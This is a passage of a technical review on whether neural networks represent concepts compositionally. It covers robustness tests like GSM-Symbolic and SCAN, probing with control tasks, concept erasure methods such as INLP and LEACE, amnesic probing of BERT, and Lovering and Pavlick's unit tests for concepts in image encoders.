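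Another question is whether the supposedly irrelevant clauses really are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, retests the effect with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Across all of these questions, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked every clause and kept only the 117 it judged irrelevant, such as a bulk discount for purchases larger than the one in the question. On these, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

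The post concludes that the models had made a reasonable guess, since people seldom mention a detail for no reason. This is convincing for some of the rejected clauses, such as one saying that a few of a player's three-point baskets had later turned out to be two-pointers. It is less convincing for the kiwis, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. The filter may also have kept the easiest clauses, since it kept 12% of them and a second model kept 36%. But the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the second model's selection. GPT-4o had lost almost 32 points in 2024, so the result casts doubt on the original interpretation as well as on its relevance to newer models.

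Other recent results vary with the kind of change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) covers 13 ways of altering problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. All models did fairly well when the changes only substituted content, but the open models did much worse when the text itself was distorted, and some scored zero. Failing on distorted text doesn't show that a model can't reason about a legible problem. Reasoning models also did clearly worse on another benchmark, RoR-Bench, when only the numbers were changed, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). So the large drops of 2024 don't describe the best models of early 2026, but we still can't assume that models are robust to every harmless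 change.

### Held-out combinations

When researchers test a model with templates, they usually don't know which versions were in its training data. They can avoid this problem by training a model themselves and leaving chosen combinations of familiar parts out of the training data.

*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a dataset for testing compositional behaviour. It contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each paired with the matching sequence of actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. In one split, the training data include "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. The test commands combine "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice". A compositional system should have no difficulty with this command, because it has already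 learned "jump" and "twice".

According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the recurrent networks of the time were almost perfect when SCAN's commands were split at random, but very poor on the held-out word "jump" and on action sequences longer than any in training. The contrast shows that a random split is a weak test. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) analyses it using a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position where it appeared during training. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions where they did not appear during training. A random split of SCAN probably requires only weak systematicity, while the held-out "jump" is meant to require strong systematicity.

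COGS, by Kim and Linzen (2020), applies the idea to English sentences, which a network has to translate into logical formulas. For example, if "octopus" occurs in the training sentences only as a subject, a test sentence might be "the fish ate the octopus", for which the correct formula, in simplified notation, is eat(agent: fish, patient: octopus). Other test sentences have deeper nesting than any training sentence, or have a phrase such as "on the plate" modifying the subject when such phrases modify only objects in training.

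Both benchmarks turned out to be imperfect tests. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings and colleagues replied to Lake and Baroni that SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues cite their argument that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score. Wu and colleagues rewrote the COGS formulas without changing their meaning, for example by removing irrelevant symbols, and the same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures. Some of the earlier failures on COGS had therefore come from the format of the answer.

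*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) describes later methods that improve on the early scores and reach near-perfect accuracy on both benchmarks, but they need additional training data or special architectures that have not been shown to work well elsewhere. Researchers still use the benchmarks to compare training methods, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026). The original design no longer serves its purpose for a general-purpose language model, because training data drawn from much of the web contains "jump twice" many times, and quite possibly SCAN itself.

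### What success and failure show

Pavlick calls behavioural evidence of this kind "neither necessary nor sufficient" for compositionality. In her example, a system learns from pictures of blue squares and red circles and must then name a blue circle. If the system has separate parts for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", it can do this by recombining them.

A system could also succeed without compositional representations. Nobody can fully inspect a large model's training data, so it may have included blue circles. Even if it did not, "unseen" is hard to define for a network that represents things as points in space. The point for a blue circle might lie between those for a red circle and a blue square, and the system could get the answer right by interpolating. Pavlick compares this to numbers. Two lies between one and three, but nobody would say it is composed of them.

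Comparative psychologists have met the same problem. In one test, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, which seems to require the concept of sameness. But Vegner and colleagues describe experiments in which some animals passed the test by responding to how varied a set was.

Pavlick's argument about failure is less familiar. A system with perfectly good parts can call a blue circle a "red circle" because it misperceived the colour. It has combined its parts correctly, but one of them was the wrong part. It can also perceive the colour reasonably well and still give the wrong answer because of what it expects. By Bayes' rule,

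P(blue | picture) / P(red | picture) = [P(picture | blue) / P(picture | red)] · [P(blue) / P(red)]

Suppose, hypothetically, that the picture is three times as likely if the object is blue than if it is red, but that red objects were nine times as common in training. The odds of blue to red are then 3 · 1/9 = 1/3, so the system should answer "red". A program with explicit symbols and rules would do the same if it took probabilities into account.

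The SCAN networks may have been in a similar position. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes their failure to real biases in the training set. "Jump" never occurred with "twice" in thousands of commands, so a learner could reasonably infer that the two never occur together.

BERT's frequency effects also look different in this light. Pavlick compares three kinds of learner:

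| Learner | Word frequency affects errors | Handles unseen subject–verb pairs | Errors follow from misread words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns about each word separately | yes | no | no |
| Applies the rule and reads every word correctly | no | yes | makes no errors |
| Applies the rule but sometimes misreads a word | yes | not always | yes |

The frequency effects rule out only a model that applies the rule and never misclassifies a word. A model that has rarely seen a word may misclassify it as singular or plural, and so apply the right rule to the wrong category. If "run" is far more common than "runs", the model may also favour "run" even when the subject requires "runs", much as the picture system favours red.

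This defence could excuse any failure, so it needs to be tested. One way is to examine the parts separately, as the last column of the table suggests. Suppose a system names the colour correctly in 90% of pictures and the shape in 80%. It must get both right in at least 70%, because the two kinds of error together can affect at most 30%. If it names the whole object correctly only 50% of the time, misperceived parts cannot be the full explanation. If it names the whole object correctly 72% of the time, they may well be.

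### What a test has to control for

A model's exposure to test material during training is the hardest thing to control. The safest method is to train a model on known data and record how often each part and each combination occurs. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models trained for the purpose. Invented words are a partial substitute when a model's training data is secret. *Generalization without systematicity* points out that a person who learns the adjective "daxy" can immediately use it in any number of sentences. A researcher can define such a word in the prompt so that it is new to the model, though the sentence around it may be very familiar.

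The intended rule and simpler rules should also give different answers on the test items, as they do for "The dog near the cats". Altered and original items need to match in length, size of numbers and answer format, or the analysis has to correct for the differences. The altered text should still be something a person might write, for the same reasons that apply when words are deleted. If the alteration is supposed to leave the answer unchanged, people who haven't seen the original should give the same answer to the altered version. The sample needs many different templates, because extra versions of the same template add much less information.

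A model that fails a test with all these controls may have no compositional representations, or it may have them and not use them. Vegner and colleagues compare the second case to a child who understands that hidden objects still exist but is too distracted to look for one. In a network, a later component could discard structure that an earlier one had built. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) observes that studies of irrelevant clauses agree about the behaviour but do not locate the failure inside the model. More test items of the same kind would not locate it either.

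## Reading properties out of representations and erasing them

When a model fails a behavioural test, researchers examine its internal vectors, most often with a probe, to find out whether it has the relevant structure at all.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's vectors record each word's part of speech. The researcher first freezes the model, so that its weights stay the same throughout. The next step is to run it on many sentences, save the vector h that a chosen layer computes for each word, and pair each vector with the correct label, such as "noun" or "verb". The researcher then fits a classifier to most of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the others. The simplest choice is a linear probe:

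P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of learned weights for each label, and b has one constant for each label. A label's score is the dot product of its row with h, plus its constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probe divides the space of vectors with a flat boundary and predicts the label from the side h is on.

A more flexible probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer, softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. It can pick up properties that no flat boundary separates. (Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to look for a game board.)

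### Is it the model or the probe?

High probe accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe also learns. If h identifies the word, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. It would then label most words correctly even if the model didn't use parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always get tag 17. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

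They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. On vectors from ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Its extra 0.1 point of accuracy on the real task is no evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and real-task accuracy by 0.1 point.

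In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the flexible probe often mislabelled the singular proper noun "Systems" as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. If they are right, a researcher using a flexible probe to look for compositional structure might mistake structure the probe built for structure in the representations.

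Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's input word vectors through untrained recurrent layers, and a linear probe on the output still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer. The untrained network did much worse when the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically (79.9%, against 89.7% for ELMo's first layer). So the probe could identify most parts of speech without trained recurrent layers, but training them made sentence structure easier to extract.

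Control accuracy for parts of speech also varied between these representations, from 75.7% for the untrained network to 65.2% for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so the probe must use something else to predict parts of speech. But the variation also means that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for a related reason. Its prompting-based probe looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on one, although the paper's other results suggested otherwise.

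Testing the probe on words missing from its training data guards against memorisation more directly, because the probe can only guess the random tags of new words.

Memorised words are only one possible shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning succeed when patched into the model. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.)

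The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation actually encodes a property. The model may still never use that property.

### Erasing a property with INLP

To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher can remove it from the vectors and see what changes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

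1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, and scale its weights to get a direction w of length 1.
2. Replace every vector x by x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product w·x is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2, so the new vector is (2, 1) − 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. This step makes every vector's dot product with w zero, so the classifier gives them all the same score.

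One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each carry part of the information. The example also shows the cost of repeating. After one round, all vectors lie on a single line through (0.8, −0.6). If a second classifier can still predict the property from positions on that line, INLP removes the line as well, and every vector becomes (0, 0). Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, but each round still deletes everything that varied along the chosen direction, whether or not it had to do with the property. (Lovering and Pavlick used probes and INLP on visual concepts.)

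Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of erasure to a set of word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still classified 85.0% of them correctly.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

An invented example shows how this can happen. One class has the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), and a logistic regression fitted to them gets weights of zero. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and a neural network can learn an equivalent function.

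According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), linear guardedness, the usual formal standard of linear erasure, holds exactly when the class averages are equal. The paper warns that some linear scores can remain informative under other measures. In the example, a straight line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) classifies three of the four points correctly. A property can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unpredictable across a whole dataset of professions but still predictable among the nurses.

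Later linear methods aim to do less damage. Mean Projection skips the repeated training and removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other vectors to the average of that class. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that makes the class averages equal, where "smallest" refers to the average squared distance that the vectors move. For a property with two values, let u be the direction of length 1 between the class averages, and measure x from the overall average. Any replacement of the form

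x − (v·x)u, with v·u = 1

makes the averages equal. Mean Projection sets v = u. LEACE chooses the v that makes the average of (v·x)² as small as possible, so it takes into account how the coordinates vary together.

Suppose u = (1, 0), the coordinates have variances 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. Mean Projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), and the average squared change is 2. For LEACE, v = (1, −1), which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), and the average squared change is 1. The change is smaller because LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains that another method, SPLINCE, achieves linear guardedness while also preserving the covariance between the vectors and the labels of a chosen task.

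None of these methods protects against a nonlinear probe. Obliviator, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), targets nonlinear dependence between the vectors and the unwanted property. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that nonlinear methods have usually offered limited guarantees, so a failed probe may only mean that the property has become harder to recover. It proposes an autoencoder, a network that compresses vectors and reconstructs them, and proves that the property is completely erased if certain conditions hold for the whole population of vectors. A finite sample can't fully confirm these conditions.

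### Readable but not used

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to compare how well a probe can read a property with how much the model's performance drops when the property is erased. They erased six linguistic properties from BERT's 768-dimensional final-layer vectors and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Only a linear step follows the final layer, so linear erasure reasonably matches what that step can use.

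Before erasure, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time, because in this version of the test it was visible in the input. The numbers below are percentages, except in the last column.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 738 |
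| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 585 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 264 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 133 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 36 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 22 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property a probe can read need not matter to the model's output.

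Phrase boundaries matter slightly more in a second version of the test, where the word is masked. BERT scored 57.7% on this version before anything was erased. Erasing phrase starts lowered the score by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Erasing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, so BERT may also use them earlier on.

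Erasing part-of-speech information affected predictions of some words much more than others. In the masked version, erasing the 12-tag information lowered BERT's accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT often failed to choose a function word at all, predicting "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had previously predicted "and", "of" and "a".

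### How much of the damage comes from the eraser?

The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that random removal was even more harmful. BERT's accuracy on visible words fell to 8.7% after INLP erased grammatical relations, and to 4.7% after the same number of random projections. The 45-tag parts of speech also failed this check.

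Mean Projection and LEACE erased grammatical relations by removing only 41 directions. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5% with Mean Projection and 86.8% with LEACE, but stayed near 94% when the researchers removed 41 random directions instead. So BERT relied on grammatical relations, but erasing them lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with the 87 points that Elazar and colleagues had measured. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report one run per experiment and cover only BERT.

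Both groups also checked whether they had removed too much by attaching the correct labels to the erased vectors and retraining the prediction step. In the original experiment, accuracy on grammatical relations recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information. With Mean Projection and LEACE, accuracy rose to nearly 97%, higher than before erasure. This suggests that these methods removed little else, but the test is lenient because correct labels can give BERT information that its own vectors never contained.

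An erased property can also come back, because later layers are nonlinear and can rebuild it from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12-tag parts of speech in one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A small effect on the output after an early erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues theoretically that, under its assumptions, training a network against a probe to remove a concept does not produce the network that drops the right information.

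### A post-mortem on two popular methods

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They used two established methods, and both failed when the researchers tested the assumptions behind them.

The first method is to inspect attention weights. If the position of "Labradoodle" gives a high weight to the position of "dog", the researcher concludes that the model has related the two words. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (2024) had reported that attention patterns could distinguish sentences with real pairs of this kind from sentences with unrelated nouns. But inferring a relation from a weight assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word originally there. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers the vectors had become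 much less similar to the original word vectors, measured by the angle between them. They also found that the attention maps still looked linguistically meaningful after they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores. They give no figures for either finding, so readers can't judge how large the effects were.

This is a good reason not to treat a picture of attention in a deep layer as a diagram of relations between words, but it doesn't show that the information about the words has disappeared. A layer could rotate every vector by 90 degrees, which would reduce the similarity to zero without losing any information, and a probe trained on that layer could still identify the words. The 2024 finding that attention patterns differ also still holds, although *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* conceded that its experiments could not explain what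 the differences imply.

The second method is close to ordinary probing. It predicts human-listed properties of a word, such as "is a bird" for "raven", from the word's vector in BERT's lookup table. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) had already examined this method in detail, and the post-mortem draws on its results. One dataset lists 2,526 properties for 541 nouns. The researchers compared the classifier's ten highest-ranked properties with the real list, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real properties found. BERT's vectors scored 0.25. The property lists themselves, used as input to predict the same lists, scored only 0.27, so most of the limit comes from the data and the method.

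When Abdelhalim and colleagues gave each noun randomly chosen properties, the score was 0.10. They describe shuffled properties as scoring nearly as well as real ones, which overstates their results. Still, random properties should not be in BERT's vectors, and 0.10 is well above the 0.01 for a table of random numbers.

Another test replaced only the categories, so that a raven might become a fruit and a musical instrument, and the score barely moved, from 0.25 to 0.23. The nouns have about 13 properties each on average, and only a few of them are categories, so replacing those could lower the overall score only slightly. We can't tell from this score whether the classifier predicted the false categories, and it can't support a claim that BERT's vectors contain the true ones.

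A second dataset has people's ratings of how strongly each word relates to 62 qualities, such as brightness. The rank correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.74. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with a meaningless number, the difference in length between the word and the name of the quality, the correlation was still 0.71. They attribute this to the many ties in the length-based rankings.

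A different measure did distinguish the real data from the meaningless length differences. It is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the property data that are still its neighbours in the predictions. For the ratings, this share was 56% with the real data and 30% with the length differences. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors and the human data agree on which words are similar, but that the method can't establish which properties make them similar. For example, "raven" may be near "crow" in both even if no component of the vector stands for "bird".

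This undermines studies that use prediction scores to infer which properties the vectors store, especially those that rank properties by how well the vectors supposedly capture them. Herasimchyk and colleagues expect the problem to extend to other models' vectors, because it arises mainly from the data and the method. That is plausible for long, sparse lists of properties, since 67% of the properties in the first dataset belong to only one noun and a classifier can't learn those from other nouns. The problem is less serious for a probe that predicts a single common property, such as singular or plural, on balanced data with new words in the test set. Such a probe would score about 50% with random labels. The experiments also used only BERT's lookup table, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, so they don't test whether later layers represent a role such as "subject" in the same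 way for different words.

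## Lovering and Pavlick's unit tests for concepts

Testing whether a network represents a part the same way wherever it occurs is easier when researchers choose the parts and control every combination of them. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) did this with pictures of simple shapes. They studied five image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. Only one was a transformer and none was a language model, so the results don't show how networks represent sentences. But researchers could run the same tests on any network that computes vectors.

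### A theory of concepts as a specification

Lovering and Pavlick argue that whether a model has symbolic concepts depends on what the system does and why, not on whether it stores explicit symbols or vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn had conceded that a network could implement a classical architecture, but did not explain how to recognise one that does. Lovering and Pavlick try to fill this gap by writing a specification, as a programmer would for software, that lists the operations a system must support and the conditions the results must meet. In programming, a unit test is a short check of one such condition.

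They took the conditions from Jerry Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, which sets out five criteria:

1. Concepts are particular things in the mind that work as "mental causes and effects".
2. Concepts apply to things in the world.
3. Concepts are constituents of thoughts and of other concepts, and a complex concept gets its content from its constituents.
4. People learn many of their concepts.
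5. Concepts are public, so two people who share a concept have tokens of the same type.

("Token" has its philosophical sense here. A token is a single occurrence of something, and a type is what all its occurrences have in common.)

Lovering and Pavlick combine the second and fifth criteria into one test, split the third into two, and turn the first into a fourth test. They omit the criterion about learning, since few would dispute that today's networks learn their concepts. They regard the criteria they use as fairly uncontroversial and expect them to apply to rival theories too, such as those that treat concepts as causal models. They don't claim that Fodor's theory is the right standard for language technology.

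### Four functions and four tests

The specification requires four functions:

- `encode` turns a picture x into a vector.
- `predict` turns the vector into a name for the picture.
- `has_concept` takes a vector and a concept, such as "oval", and returns true if the vector encodes that concept.
- `ablate` removes a concept from a vector.

The system uses `encode` and `predict` to name pictures. The other two functions are diagnostic tools. In the table, c is one of the concepts that make up the picture.

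| Test | Fodor's criteria | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `is_grounded` | 2 and 5 | `predict` gives the correct name for x |
| `is_token_of_type` | 3 | `has_concept` is true for every c in x |
| `is_modular` | 3 | After `ablate` removes c, `has_concept` is false for c and true for the other concepts in x |
| `is_causal` | 1 | After `ablate` removes c, `predict` can only guess about c but is as good as before on everything else |

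The first test falls under practical explainability, because it changes the picture and checks the model's output. The other three need access to the model's internal representation. `is_token_of_type` only reads the representation, while `is_modular` and `is_causal` also alter it.

Lovering and Pavlick used linear probes for both `predict` and `has_concept`. For `ablate` they used INLP, which erases a property one direction at a time. They report results after only the first round, which removes the most salient direction. They stress that the tests evaluate the whole system, including these tools. If a system fails, the same vectors might still pass with a better version of `ablate`.

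### Eighteen kinds of picture

Each picture contains rectangles, ovals or polygons, in a horizontal, vertical or ring layout, with clean or fuzzy outlines. This gives 3 · 3 · 2 = 18 classes, each with an invented name. A "dax" has ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout. A "blick" has rectangles instead of ovals, and a "slup" differs from a dax only in its layout. Lovering and Pavlick generated 1,000 training images per class, varying the size and position of the shapes.

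Three of the encoders were pretrained, and the researchers left their weights unchanged. One was a residual network, a common design for image recognition, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The other two, a residual network and a vision transformer, came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions. A vision transformer treats patches of a picture much as a language model treats tokens of text. The remaining two encoders, a residual network and a small convolutional network, learned only from the new pictures.

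The researchers also gave 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to name new pictures. The majority answer was correct only 63% of the time, because people had trouble with distinctions such as clean versus fuzzy outlines. Lovering and Pavlick argue that this doesn't undermine the study, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. This is reasonable, but it makes the "human" standard in `is_grounded` an ideal observer who sees every difference the designers put into the pictures.

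### Grounding

For `is_grounded`, Lovering and Pavlick built minimal pairs. They sampled 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and drew each set in all 18 versions. A dax and a blick from the same set therefore differ only in shape and what follows directly from it. If the shape determines the name, `predict` should return "dax" for the first and "blick" for the second. The models named about 98% of the pictures correctly.

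Because the models did this so easily, Lovering and Pavlick added a misleading clue. They paired each class with a colour in training, so that 99% of the daxes might be red, for example. In the test pictures, colour no longer predicted class. The pretrained models still got about 75% right, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour matched class in all the training pictures, they classified by shape rather than colour about half the time. The models without pretraining did worse, and the researchers conclude that pretraining had given the others a preference for shape.

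That comparison mixes the effects of pretraining and freezing. The pretrained encoders stayed frozen, so only the linear probe on top of them could learn to rely on colour, while the other models' encoders learned from the new pictures. Part of the advantage may therefore come from freezing the encoder rather than from pretraining it.

Like the system that calls a blue circle red, a system with explicit symbols could make these colour mistakes. Lovering and Pavlick mention naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies the evidence from separate features. With 99% correlation, a non-red class is red in only 0.01/17 of its pictures, because the other 17 colours share the remaining 1%. Redness therefore favours "dax" over "blick" by

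0.99 / (0.01 / 17) = 1,683 to 1

A naive Bayes program would call a red blick a dax unless the evidence from its shape outweighed the evidence from its color. So the drop from 98% to 75% shows what the models learned from misleading data, but not whether they have symbols.

Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge another gap in `is_grounded`. Fodor's criteria require the internal concept to be tied to the world, but the test checks only the model's answers, so a model could respond correctly to shapes without having a concept of shape. The researchers call this a "loophole" and rely on `is_causal` to rule it out, since a model that passes both tests must base its correct answers on the internal concepts. No model passed `is_causal`, so the possibility remains.

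### Reusable types

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that reasoning depends on treating different occurrences of a concept as the same. The premises "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "rabbits" has the same meaning in both, not just a similar one.

`is_token_of_type` applies this idea to the pictures. To test layout, Lovering and Pavlick trained a probe on three classes of clean ovals that differed only in layout, then tested it on classes with other shapes. If the network represents "vertical" differently for ovals and rectangles, the probe should fail on rectangles. In an easier version, they trained the layout probe on 15 classes and tested it on only three new ones.

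The probes were more than 99% accurate on the classes used for training. On new classes, they were still around 75% accurate in the harder version, and more accurate in the easier one. Chance was 33% for layout and shape but 50% for stroke (clean or fuzzy), so the same score is less impressive for stroke. Lovering and Pavlick attribute the difference between the versions to the training data, since a probe that has seen only ovals cannot learn which features of "vertical ovals" belong to "vertical".

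This is decent evidence that the vectors contain a component for each property, and that this component carries over between combinations. It doesn't show that occurrences of "vertical" are the same, because a linear probe only requires them to fall on the same side of a boundary. Lovering and Pavlick also don't report scores for an untrained encoder, a control that Hewitt and Liang used. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the transfer comes from what the encoders learned and how much from the simplicity of the pictures.

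### Modularity

If a name such as "John" can fit into any number of sentences, we should be able to remove it from "John loves Mary" and leave "___ loves Mary" intact. The `is_modular` test applies the same idea to images. Removing the layout from a dax should leave clean ovals with an empty slot for the layout.

Lovering and Pavlick removed one whole dimension at a time, for example all three layouts together. They then checked that `has_concept` accuracy was at or below chance on that dimension and above 75% on the other two, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. High accuracy on the removed dimension would mean that `ablate` had failed, while low accuracy on the others would mean that the concepts were entangled, so a network could not drop "vertical" without losing some of "oval".

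All the models largely passed. With varied training data, accuracy was low on the removed dimension and high on the rest. When the diagnostic tools were trained on only one set of classes, the results were less consistent, and erasing one concept sometimes damaged another. Lovering and Pavlick think the models might pass without reservation if one accepts that learning modular concepts requires enough training data.

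For CLIP's vision transformer, in the easier version, accuracy on the erased layout was far below chance. That counts as a pass, but a classifier with no information about the layout should be right about a third of the time. If it is right much less often, its wrong answers depend on the true layout, so the slot must still have contained some information about it.

### Causality

The last test checks whether the model uses these components when it names a picture. After erasing layout, Lovering and Pavlick ran `predict` on the altered vectors. A model that depends on the erased component should still tell a dax from a blick, which differ in shape, but should confuse a dax with a slup, which differ only in layout. The researchers scored the answers separately for each dimension, so if the picture is a dax, the answer "slup" is right about shape and stroke but wrong about layout. The pass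 marks were the same as before.

Every model failed because the names stayed far above chance accuracy on the erased dimension, whether the classes were familiar or new and however many classes the tools had been trained on. Further rounds of INLP reduced this accuracy, but they also reduced accuracy on all the other dimensions, which also counts as a failure.

Lovering and Pavlick titled this part of their paper "Representations are *Not* Causal". Pavlick was more cautious in a September 2022 lecture. She gave the other three tests a tick and this one a warning sign, and concluded that representations of parts "might be causally implicated" in representations of wholes.

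### Were the probes retrained?

Lovering and Pavlick do not say whether they retrained the probes after erasing a concept, and how much the modularity and causality results show depends on this. The test conditions use the same `has_concept` function before and after erasure, and Pavlick's slides show a layout classifier being trained, then INLP, then classifiers that take the altered vectors as input. Both suggest that the probes were not retrained.

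A fixed probe is a poor check of erasure because its accuracy falls to chance once `ablate` removes the directions the probe relies on, even if the layout can still be read from some other direction. That is why Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP to train a new classifier in every round.

Keeping the weights of `predict` fixed is the right choice, because the test is whether the model, as already trained, uses the erased component to get from vector to name. A retrained `predict` could learn another way to do this, so a high score would show only that information about the layout was still available.

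`predict` had only the altered vectors as input, whether or not it was retrained. If it still got the layout right far more often than chance, those vectors still contained information about the layout. So the layout had not been fully erased in the models that passed `is_modular`. The test showed only the weaker result that `has_concept` could no longer detect it. The other half of `is_modular` is sounder, because probes for shape and stroke could not have kept working if the erased directions had been essential to them.

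### Concepts across layers

Lovering and Pavlick considered the possibility that the causal structure exists but unfolds over several layers. Early layers might represent "oval" and "horizontal", and later layers might combine them into a single symbol for "dax" that determines the name. Erasing "horizontal" from the final vector would then be too late to change the name.

To test this they trained probes for the three dimensions at each layer, along with a new classifier that predicted the full class directly. On their hypothesis, the parts should become readable before the whole, and mistakes about the whole should follow from mistakes about the parts. (They write that the errors should multiply, but if the mistakes are independent it is the accuracies that do. Probes with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 95% would all be right about 68% of the time.)

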